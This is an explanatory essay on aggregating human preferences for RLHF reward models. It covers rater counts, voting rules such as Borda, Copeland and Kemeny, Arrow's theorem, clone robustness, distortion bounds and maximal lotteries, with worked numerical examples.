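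The worked example suggests why. Moving one rating from a question with twenty raters to a question with none raises the expected squared error on the old question by 0.0003 and lowers it on the new one by 0.0067. A project that has to predict opinion on every question on a list should therefore start by getting some answers to all of them. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions, spreading a large enough budget over more items can also be better when the ratings are yes-or-no comparisons.

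### How many votes it takes to find a true ranking

When a true answer exists, the choice of aggregation rule also affects how many raters are needed. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) studied this in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* for voters who each rank m options that have a true ranking.

The analysis uses a model due to Mallows, in which a voter compares every pair of options and gets each comparison right with probability p > 1/2. If the comparisons form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the voter starts again. Voters make their mistakes independently.

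| Rule | What it counts | Votes needed to recover the whole ranking as m grows |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny, Copeland, ranked pairs, Schulze | Head-to-head majorities | Logarithmic in m |
| Borda count | Every position in the ranking | At most polynomial in m |
| Plurality | First places only | Exponential in m |

The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts voters' pairwise preferences least often. Under this model, no rule needs fewer votes. For the other rules in the first row, the number of votes needed also grows logarithmically with the number of options, because they too return the true ranking whenever the majority is right about every pair. The chance that the majority is wrong about a given pair falls exponentially with the number of votes. Doubling the number of options roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could go wrong, but a fixed number of extra votes offsets this.

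Plurality does badly because voters rarely rank a bad option first. The chance that a voter ranks the option in true position i first is proportional to φ^(i − 1), where φ = (1 − p)/p. If p is 0.6 and there are ten options, about one vote in 45 puts one of the two worst options first. With twenty options, it is about one in 2,700, and until such a vote arrives, both options have zero votes and plurality can only order them arbitrarily. More accurate voters make this problem worse because they rank bad options first even less often.

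Asking voters to approve their top k options has a similar problem. *Who is in Your Top Three?* (2019) reports that, for any fixed k, the number of votes needed to recover the ranking is exponential in the number of options. If everyone approves three, the votes provide little evidence about whether the fifteenth option is better than the sixteenth. *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* proposes asking each voter to approve a random number of options instead, which reduces the number of votes needed to a polynomial.

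These results are about recovering a whole ranking. If the aim is only to find the best option, plurality may work well. Caragiannis and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Chierichetti and Kleinberg suggesting that plurality is close to the best possible rule for that task, though in a somewhat different model.

### What more raters can't fix

All of these vote counts assume that raters make mistakes independently. Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, call this unrealistic when voters influence each other. Even slight dependence limits how accurate a crowd's average can be. If every pair of raters has errors with a correlation of 0.05, a plain average over 20 raters is as accurate as one over about 10 independent raters. An average over 1,000 is as accurate as one over about 19.6 independent raters, and adding more never raises that figure above 20.

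Some of this dependence is avoidable. Kagrecha and colleagues cite research showing that people who see each other's estimates can make errors that don't average out even in a large crowd. They recommend collecting answers separately, but this doesn't help if the raters already share a misconception.

If most people are wrong in the same way, adding raters makes the wrong answer more certain to win. Asking an extra question can help. Suppose 60% of raters think Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40% correctly say Canberra, and we also ask them what share of people will say Canberra. Those who say Sydney might guess 10%, and those who say Canberra might guess 30% because they know the mistake is common. The average guess is 18%, well below the actual 40%. The "surprisingly popular" method therefore picks Canberra, because it chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.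 *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (Hosseini and Mandal, 2024) gives conditions under which a version for rankings finds the truth even though the experts are outnumbered. The method doesn't settle disagreements about values, where an opinion's unexpected popularity is no reason to think it right.

An unrepresentative sample is a problem for opinion surveys too. If the share of yeses among crowdworkers differs from the share in the whole population by 5 percentage points, this adds a squared error of 0.0025 however many crowdworkers answer. In the worked example, a plain average has the same sampling error with 80 raters, so beyond 80 the choice of raters matters more than their number.

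A learned aggregator trained on a target group of crowdworkers would reproduce this bias, but the target group can be recruited separately from the input raters. A project could pay a representative sample of people to answer the 1,000 training questions, and the network could learn how crowdworkers' answers differ from the sample's. It would then correct for that difference on later questions, as long as the difference stayed roughly the same.

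## Averaged comparisons as a voting rule

Suppose a survey has gone perfectly, and an AI company knows exactly how a population ranks three possible responses to a prompt:

| Share of the population | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | C |
| 40% | B | C | A |

There is no sampling error left to reduce, but the company still has to decide which response its chatbot should favour. A majority prefers A to both B and C, but 40% of people like A least, while B is everybody's first or second choice. A reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons from this population would rank B first. If the company removed C, which nobody ranks first, the same procedure would rank A first.

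### Arrow's theorem

Every voting rule has some problem of this kind. Arrow's theorem covers rules that take a complete ranking from each of a finite number of voters and combine them into one. With three or more options, no such rule meets all of these conditions:

1. It accepts any combination of rankings and always returns a ranking without cycles.
2. If every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking agrees.
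3. The collective order of two options depends only on how each voter orders those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
4. No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Adding raters can't get around this, because the theorem holds for any finite number of voters and already assumes that the rule has everyone's full ranking.

Majority voting on each pair meets the last three conditions but can produce cycles, as it did for the 23 voters earlier. Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that the chance of a cycle approaches 1 even with only three raters. One response may still beat all the others when there is a cycle. But *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if no response beats all the others, there must be a cycle.

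One way out is to give up the first condition and assume that preferences follow a pattern. Suppose responses differ only in length, and each person likes a response less the further it is from their ideal length. Majority preferences then never form a cycle. The example fits this pattern if A is the shortest response and C the longest, and its majority ranking is A, B, C. But real responses usually differ in tone, content and accuracy as well. Another way out is to collect information that rankings omit, such as how strong each preference is.

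*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem and a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to RLHF. Sen proved that no rule can accept all preferences, respect unanimity and give two people each the final say over at least one pair of outcomes.

Social choice theory fits RLHF imperfectly, because raters see only a few responses and the reward model has to score new ones. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) therefore adapts conditions such as unanimity to allow for some error. It also notes that some conditions may not apply. For example, "the option most voters rank first must win" has no clear meaning for a reward model, which doesn't have to choose a single winner.

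### Why Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda ranking

In the example, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its Borda score is 0.6. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 100% with C, which average to 0.7. C wins 40% of its comparisons with A and none with B, so its score is 0.2.

To see why a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks options in this order, write P(i, j) for the share of people who prefer option i to option j, and suppose the data contains every pair equally often. The best scores minimise the sum, over all pairs, of

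−P(i, j) log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − P(j, i) log σ(rⱼ − rᵢ).

The derivative with respect to rᵢ is the sum of σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − P(i, j) over the other options j. It must be zero at the minimum, so each option's predicted win rates have the same sum as its actual win rates.

Adding ½ to both totals, as if each option also faced itself, makes the predicted total f(rᵢ), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − rⱼ) over all the options. This function is the same for every option and increases with t, so an option with a higher total of actual win rates must have a higher score. The scores therefore follow the Borda ranking.

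In the example, the best scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first option | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can match all three percentages. The best fit matches A's total (120% in both columns) but reverses the majority's preference for A over B. Training the chatbot then amplifies the result. If the three responses start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the trained model gives B about 95% of the time.

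Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo, who worked on it long before RLHF. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to reward models trained on feedback from people with different preferences.

The proof requires unlimited comparisons and a free choice of scores. It also requires that all pairs appear equally often, or at least that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. In the second case, the Borda score gives more weight to opponents that appear more often. Finally, a best fit has to exist. The score of a response that always wins would keep rising, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty for large scores, which does not change the Borda ranking.

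### An option that nobody ranks first

If the company deletes C, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A wins it 0.6 to 0.4. With β = 0.1, the trained model then gives A 98% of the time, as in the earlier two-response example. When C was in the data, it gave A about 5% of the time.

Arrow's third condition is about changes in how people rank a fixed set of options, and Borda violates it too. Suppose C stays in the set, but the 40% who ranked the responses B, C, A now rank them B, A, C. Nobody has changed how they rank A relative to B, but A's score rises to 0.8 while B's stays at 0.7, so A takes first place.

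A defender of Borda could argue that C is relevant, because 40% of people put A below C as well as B, which suggests that they dislike A quite a lot. But Borda measures this dislike by counting the options they rank between B and A. An election has an official list of candidates, whereas in RLHF the options are whatever a language model happened to generate. Here, B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn for comparison, and it's hard to see why the population's verdict on A and B should depend on that.

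### Near-duplicates

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and these can also change the winner. The table assumes that people rank versions of the same answer next to each other and are evenly split over which is better.

| Responses in the data | A's Borda score | B's Borda score (each version) | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
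| A, four versions of B, C | 0.60 | 0.58 | A |
| A, B, four versions of C | 0.60 | 0.88 | B |

Adding versions of B makes B lose, because they take up comparisons that B would otherwise have had with C. Adding versions of C helps B, because more of B's comparisons are then with C or something like it.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a close enough copy of a response changes the other scores as little as one likes, and the copy scores almost the same as the original. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit isn't robust in this sense, and that weighting each response by how unusual it is makes the fit robust.

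Each response is represented as a point in a space where similar responses are close together. Its weight is the fraction of the space closer to it than to any other response in the data. For example, three responses at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a fourth response is added right next to the third, those two have a combined weight of 0.42, and the weights of the first two fall only to 0.34 and 0.24.

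Procaccia and colleagues tried this on descriptions of Paris written by a language model, which also simulated raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave the highest average reward to romance. After they added near-copies to the data, it gave the highest reward to art, while the weighted method's rewards barely changed. They say the study doesn't show how often duplicates cause trouble in practice.

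The weights also depend on how developers measure similarity, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Even with the weights, the ranking of A and B still depends on C. B comes first if C's weight is above a fifth, and that weight depends on how much of the space lies closest to C rather than how often C was sampled.

### Strong preferences and compromise

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is the share of other responses that a rater likes less, averaged over raters. A rater who ranks the response last contributes 0, whether they find it slightly worse than the alternatives or can't stand it.

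They give the example of a chatbot that helps school students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 points. The average user gains 3.2 points, but the information wins only 20% of its comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour leaving it out. A majority vote would do the same. Without a measure of how strong preferences are, neither rule can account for the minority having much more at stake.

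Borda also penalises divisive options. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, half of the raters get high utility from certain options and the other half get none. Under the Borda formula, one such option with an average utility of 0.95 scores the same as an uncontroversial option with an average of 0.425. The reward model the researchers fitted followed the Borda scores closely.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda does agree with average utility if raters' departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. Ordinary differences in taste might roughly meet these conditions, but opinions about the Pell Grant information don't, because they vary far more than opinions about most other advice.

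In another experiment, the conflict was between two criteria instead of two groups of people. Raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on all the data gave the harmful answer the higher score for 25% of the jailbreaks, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness data. Their alternative model predicts a range of scores for each response. Judging responses by the bottom of that range reduced the figure to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness only slightly, from 68% to 66%.

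There is still a decent case for Borda as a way of finding compromises. In the A, B, C example, choosing B gives 60% of people their second choice, while choosing A gives 40% their last. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda tends to choose a response that no group strongly objects to, though critics say this favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

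*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same preferences in an example about favourite colours, and calls Borda's choice counterintuitive. Whether it is a bad choice depends on how strong the preferences are, which the rankings don't record. B is a good compromise if the 60% like it nearly as much as A, but A is probably better if they find B almost as bad as C and the other 40% don't care much either way.

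### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Developers can change the voting rule without changing the reward model's loss function. If several raters judge each pair, developers can replace the raters' answers with the majority's verdict before fitting the model. Each option's share of the votes in a pair then becomes 0 or 1, and its Borda score becomes the fraction of head-to-head contests it wins. Ranking options by the number of contests they win is called the Copeland rule.

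In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent AI projects take majority votes first and treat the lost detail as noise. This step can therefore change which response wins, even though it looks like data cleaning.

The Copeland rule always ranks an option first if it beats each of the others by majority (a Condorcet winner). Deleting C or adding versions of B would make no difference here. But Copeland treats a 51% majority like a unanimous vote, so it discards even more information about the minority's preferences than Borda does.

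Near-duplicates can still affect the result when majorities form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each wins one contest. Adding a slightly worse version of C gives B and C two wins each, while A still has one.

### Reward models with limited features

So far, every response has had its own score. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, because it has to judge responses that nobody has rated. Changing the score of one response therefore changes the scores of others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied what happens when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and tested two requirements:

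- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers one response to another, it must get a higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can represent that ranking, the method must return it.

The A, B, C example violates the second requirement, because the majority's ranking is A, B, C but Borda returns B, A, C. The Bradley–Terry fit does satisfy Pareto optimality when each response has its own score. Ge and colleagues prove that with limited features the fit can fail both requirements, as can any other method that minimises a loss from a broad family of convex functions.

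In a simplified version of their construction, 60% of raters score each response by the first feature plus three times the second, so they rank the responses W, X, Z, Y. The other 40% want as little of the first feature as possible, so they rank the responses Z, Y, X, W.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
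| Z | −0.01 | 0.005 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers Z to Y, but Y gets the higher reward. The best-fitting reward is about 0.19 times the first feature plus 0.13 times the second, and it depends mostly on the five comparisons that raters disagree about. Y and Z have such similar features that ranking them correctly would hardly reduce the loss, and the change in weights needed to do so would make the other predictions worse.

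The error does almost no harm here because the two responses are nearly identical. Complete agreement on a comparison is also rare when there are many raters. But Halpern and colleagues note that every standard voting rule respects unanimity when it can return any ranking, so a method that violates unanimity fails to meet a very basic requirement.

Taking majority labels first fixes only one of the two failures. Ge and colleagues prove that a loss based on majority labels gives pairwise majority consistency, but that no linear rule of this kind can guarantee Pareto optimality from majority labels alone. When the features make it impossible to respect every majority, the rule has to override one of them, and the labels don't distinguish a narrow majority from a unanimous one.

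Ge and colleagues' own rule satisfies both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. An option is eligible for a place if some set of weights could put it there without contradicting a unanimous preference or an earlier placement, and the place goes to the eligible option with the most head-to-head wins. The developer has to solve many small optimisation problems, and needs to know the majority's preference on every pair and which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues also assume that each rater's ranking can come from a weighted sum of the features. They present the rule as a way to understand and compare methods, and don't claim that it trains better chatbots.

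Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. They allow a small correction to each response's score and calculate the smallest total correction that satisfies the requirements. In the table above, raising Z's reward by 0.002 would put it above Y. If majorities form a cycle, the method ignores some of them but never a unanimous preference.

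Each correction applies to only one response in the data, so the corrections can't help with new responses. A second version of the method therefore also penalises mistakes made by the feature-based part of the score. On a real dataset that recorded each rater's labels, the feature-based part alone contradicted 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than the standard fit.

### One label per comparison

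Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works so well, despite violating such basic requirements, because most datasets have only one rater per comparison. Each pair's recorded share is then 0 or 1, as it would be after a majority vote, so the reward model gives the highest score to any response that beats all the others in the data. If several people rate each comparison, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking a majority vote first.

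But the guarantee is about the recorded labels, which can differ from the population's preferences. Suppose one randomly chosen person judges each pair in the A, B, C example. A wins both of its contests with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B wins both of its contests with probability 40%, because it always beats C. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. So B is the recorded winner slightly more often than A, even though most people prefer A to each of the others.

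A reward model that learns from many similar prompts would also combine their labels, in effect recovering the 60% and 40% shares. An option's average share of recorded wins across such prompts is its Borda score. Having one rater per comparison may explain why a reward model fits its own dataset consistently, but it doesn't ensure that the model follows the majority of the population.

### Other losses and richer models

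*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) changes the loss function instead of the labels. The standard loss keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. The paper's "soft Kemeny" loss levels off near 1 for comparisons the model gets wrong and near 0 for those it gets right, so the total is roughly the number of disagreements between the model and the raters, which is what the Kemeny rule counts. In the A, B, C example, that rule returns the ranking A, B, C.

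They also propose a "soft Copeland" loss, but their proof that it agrees with the majority covers only one pair of options at a time. With several options, minimising a very sharp version of the loss amounts to minimising the same count of disagreements, so it seems closer to Kemeny than to Copeland. Losses that level off are also harder to train with, because their gradients are small when the model is confidently wrong. They don't solve the problem of limited features either, since Ge and colleagues found that even an exact Kemeny rule can violate Pareto optimality when the reward has to be linear.

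More flexible reward models don't fully solve the problem of limited features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer, fixed width and bounded weights. Three raters are enough to produce the failure in both cases. But for polynomials of degree d, the paper's example needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear model and 112 for degree 10. A model with enough flexibility for its dataset could avoid these particular failures.

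More detailed features also reveal more disagreement. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. The part caused by features that don't distinguish between responses shrinks as the features improve, while the part caused by preferences that no set of scores can fit tends to grow. For example, if three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with 67% of the vote, a model that can distinguish between them does best by giving all three the same score, which means predicting 50% for each comparison.

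In experiments on three real datasets, the total loss was often lowest with a medium number of features. This probably reflects limited data or imperfect training, because a model with unlimited data could ignore any features that made its predictions worse.

### Choosing which comparisons to collect

In the example with W, X, Y and Z, the fit neglected the difference between Y and Z because the other comparisons involved much larger differences. Hollender and Kraiczy also consider data without this imbalance, where the differences between compared responses are all the same size and are spread evenly over every direction in feature space. They prove that, under some further assumptions, a linear reward model fitted to such data satisfies Pareto optimality, even for pairs of responses outside the training data.

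For the Bradley–Terry loss, this follows from symmetry. We can represent each rater's tastes as an arrow in the space of features, pointing towards the responses they like. When comparisons cover all directions equally, only the directions of the raters' arrows are special, and the best-fitting reward points along the average of these arrows after each is scaled to the same length. If every rater prefers one response to another, this reward also scores the preferred response higher.

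In the example, the average is about −0.21 for the first feature and 0.57 for the second. Z now scores above Y, as all raters prefer. But X scores above W, although 60% of raters prefer W, so the ranking still violates pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can happen even when the data are perfectly balanced.

Developers can't easily arrange such data for a language model, because its responses tend to cluster, but they could approximate it by choosing or reweighting comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy think this would be most useful when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which agree on a comparison far more often than a large group of people does.

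## The welfare loss that more raters cannot remove

When 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, majority rule picks A and Borda picks B. To call either choice a mistake, we need a standard that isn't itself a voting rule. Most research on this question uses average utility, which is how good a response is for each person, averaged over the population. But we can't always tell from comparisons which response has the highest average utility, even if the whole population answers.

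### Why average utility?

The best-known argument for this standard is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It is about preferences between lotteries, in which each outcome has a known probability, and it has four premises:

1. Each person's preferences follow expected utility theory. This means we can assign a number (a utility) to every outcome so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.
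2. Society's preferences also follow expected utility theory.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If some people prefer one lottery and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it too.
4. Everyone agrees on the probabilities.

It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities, with positive weights. Each lottery gives a list of everyone's expected utilities. Society is indifferent between lotteries with the same list, so its utility depends only on the list. Choosing between two lotteries by a coin flip averages their lists and, because society's preferences follow expected utility theory, also averages society's utilities. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. An average requires the further premise that everyone has the same weight.

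But the theorem doesn't give us a way to compare one person's utility with another's. Multiplying someone's utilities by ten changes none of their choices, but makes them count ten times as much in the average. Researchers often give each person's favourite option a 1 and their least favourite a 0, which treats someone with a mild preference like someone whose health depends on the answer. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark also questioned whether these utilities measure wellbeing at all, since the numbers partly reflect people's attitudes to risk.

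Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that society should follow expected utility theory. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally. If giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, the theory implies that flipping a coin is no better than giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that unfair treatment is part of the outcome, so getting the dose through favouritism is a different outcome from getting it through a coin flip. This saves the theorem, but the utilities then have to cover how a decision is made, and raters don't give that information when they compare two responses.

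People also disagree about probabilities. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler describe two men who agree to a duel because each is confident of winning. Suppose each man values winning at 1, losing at −5 and staying at home at 0, and thinks he has a 90% chance of winning. Each expects 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 from the duel, so both prefer it, yet one must lose and their average utility will be −2. Philippe Mongin and others proved that when both beliefs and values differ, society can't both follow expected utility theory and always respect unanimous preferences, except in special cases such as letting one person decide. Gilboa and colleagues would respect unanimity only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. The same problem can affect raters, who might prefer a response because they share its values or because they wrongly believe its medical advice works.

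*The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training language models on diverse preferences, justifies average utility by this kind of theorem but notes that its own utilities are for fixed outcomes, not lotteries. This gap matters because raters normally choose between two finished responses and never face a lottery.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give a more practical argument in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They divide people into types with different reward functions and assume that each type's choices depend only on differences in reward, as in the Bradley–Terry model, so the zero point of a type's reward function can't be inferred from its choices. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum combines the types' rewards into a ranking that doesn't depend on these zero points.

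For example, suppose one type gives X and Y rewards of 4 and 2, and another gives them 1 and 2. If we care only about the lowest reward, Y is better. If we add 10 to all of the second type's rewards, X becomes better. X has the higher average in both cases. So comparisons alone can't tell us which response is best for the worst-off type. This problem is more about measurement than ethics, and a project could avoid it by fixing a common zero another way, perhaps by asking raters which responses they find barely acceptable. The average has a measurement problem too. If we assume every type's choices follow the same curve, a type that chooses carelessly looks like one that doesn't care much about the result.

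### Same rankings, different best response

Even if we accept average utility as the objective, the best response for the 60/40 electorate depends on how much the majority likes B, which the rankings don't show. The table gives two possibilities, with everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Utility for the 60%, if they like B | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
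| Average utility, if they like B | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Utility for the 60%, if they don't | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average utility, if they don't | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

B is best in one case and A in the other, so no rule that uses only rankings can be right both times.

We can still calculate how bad a choice could be. If the 60% like B almost as much as A, choosing A gives an average of 0.6 when nearly 1 was possible, so the best average is about 1.67 times as high. If the 60% get almost nothing from B, choosing B gives 0.4 when 0.6 was possible, a ratio of 1.5. Choosing A 45% of the time and B otherwise limits the ratio to 1.22 in either case.

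A rule's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations. A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average utility, and one with a distortion of 2 might achieve only half of it.

Distortion is very high when people give only rankings. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) summarises the earlier results for m options. Even with normalised utilities, the distortion of the best randomised rules grows at least in proportion to √m. For deterministic rules, it grows at least in proportion to m². Plurality does as well as any deterministic rule, while Borda's distortion is infinite.

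### What noisy choices reveal

Real people don't always choose the response they like better, and they probably make more mistakes when the two are close. This helps, because the mistakes contain information about how strong preferences are. Gölz and colleagues assume that someone with utilities u(x) and u(y), both between 0 and 1, prefers x to y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The number β measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. It has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty, which we'll now write as λ.

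If β is 5, someone who gives one response a 1 and the other a 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, but only 62% of the time if the responses differ by 0.1. In the 60/40 electorate, A wins 38% of its comparisons with B if the majority likes B almost as much as A, and 60% if the majority doesn't like B. Choosing the response that wins more comparisons now picks the best one in both cases.

If the chance of choosing x rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, the average win rate would depend only on the average difference, so enough comparisons would always reveal which response had the higher average utility. But the logistic curve flattens out as the difference grows. With β = 5, increasing the difference from 0 to 0.1 raises the chance of choosing x by 12 percentage points, while increasing it from 0.9 to 1 raises it by only 0.4. Strong preferences therefore count for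 less than they should. Halpern and colleagues note that with any curve other than a straight line, two populations can have identical win rates but different average utilities.

### A bound that applies to every rule

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person answers one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options, however many people answer.

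The proof describes a population in which all comparisons are uninformative. In an example with β = 5, about 2.5% of people have a utility of 1 for a response S and 0 for every other response. The rest have a utility of 0 for S and 0.01 for every other response. The first group nearly always chooses S, and the second chooses it slightly less than half the time. With the right proportions, S wins exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other response.

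The average utility of S is about 0.0247, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others, a ratio of 2.53. But the data would look the same if any other response were in S's place, so a rule can only guess which response is best. With three responses, a random guess picks S one time in three, and S's average utility is 1.68 times the expected utility of the guess. With a hundred responses, it is 2.49 times.

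| β | Chance of choosing a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The bound gets worse as raters become more reliable. As β rises, choices reveal more about which response someone prefers and less about how much they prefer it. Less reliable raters reduce the part of the loss that adding raters can't remove, but they increase sampling error. Each of their answers is closer to a coin flip, so a project needs more of them.

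These are worst cases, not estimates of how much welfare real systems lose. In the example, everyone's average utility is close to zero, and a wrong guess lowers average utility by only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The absolute loss can be larger when the ratio is smaller. If 46% of people have a utility of 1 for S and the other 54% have a utility of 0.5 for everything else, all win rates are again 50%. The ratio is only 1.72, but a wrong guess lowers average utility by 0.19. The ratio also depends on where we put zero, because adding the same amount to all utilities would bring it closer to 1.

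### Maximal lotteries

One voting rule achieves the lowest possible distortion, and it does so by allowing random choices. Suppose three equally large groups rank the responses as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose two thirds of people prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever response we choose, there is another that two thirds of people prefer. If we instead pick one of the three at random, with equal probability, we break even against always choosing A, because the random pick ties when it is A, loses when it is B, and wins by the same margin when it is C. By symmetry, it also breaks even against always choosing B or always choosing C.

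A maximal lottery is a random choice whose expected vote margin is at least zero against every option, and therefore against every other lottery. The probabilities needn't be equal. In the earlier election with 23 voters, A beat B by 1 vote, B beat C by 3 and C beat A by 7. The maximal lottery chooses A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. Against A, for instance, it loses by 1 vote with probability 7/11 and wins by 7 votes with probability 1/11, so its expected margin is zero.

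If one option beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the 60/40 electorate with perfectly consistent voters, it chooses A every time, so a rule that allows randomness can still give the minority's preferred option no chance of being chosen.

Maximal lotteries also avoid some of Borda's problems. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) characterises them by three requirements, under some technical conditions. Adding copies of an option must not change the probabilities of the others. If two electorates separately choose the same lottery, they must also choose it when combined. An option that doesn't lose to any other must be an acceptable choice.

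Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, instead of giving each response a score. They then train the language model to produce responses that people would prefer to those of an opponent, typically an earlier version of the same model. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing its strategy. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that this approximates a maximal lottery. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) describes the lottery as the equilibrium when a single agent plays against itself and the penalty disappears.

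### Why they reach the bound

The proof that maximal lotteries reach the bound replaces the logistic curve with a straight-line limit. With β = 5, for any two utilities between 0 and 1,

chance of preferring x to y − ½ ≤ 1.25 u(x) − 0.493 u(y).

Because the right-hand side is linear, the inequality still holds when we average over people and over random choices. Let x come from the maximal lottery and let y be the response with the highest average utility. The lottery at least ties with y on average, so the left-hand side can't be negative. This means 0.493 times the best average utility is at most 1.25 times the lottery's, so the ratio of the two is at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.53.

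The proof for the maximal lottery compares the lottery directly with the best response. Borda guarantees only that its winner does at least as well against a typical opponent as the best response does, so its proof has to use the straight-line limit twice, and its distortion bound is the square of the lottery's. Borda's bound is 6.4 for β = 5 and 25 for β = 10. Its true distortion may be lower, but Gölz and colleagues prove that it is always worse than the maximal lottery's and at least about twice as large when β is high.

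They suggest that a realistic β might be around 4.6, at which people choose their least preferred option over their favourite 1% of the time. A maximal lottery would then have a distortion of 2.34, so it would always deliver at least about 43% of the best possible average utility.

### How RLHF can do much worse

With a KL penalty or limit, the fair comparison is with the best model that is equally close to the reference model. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF can lose far more welfare. The table adapts an example from Gölz and colleagues, with β = 10.

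| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 999 people in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for the other person | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.0999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Comparisons won against Z | 0.06% | 0.10% | – |

Z is best by a wide margin, but suppose the reference model almost never produces it and the KL limit keeps it rare. The real choice is then between X and Y. X has 100 times the average utility of Y and would win 73% of comparisons between them.

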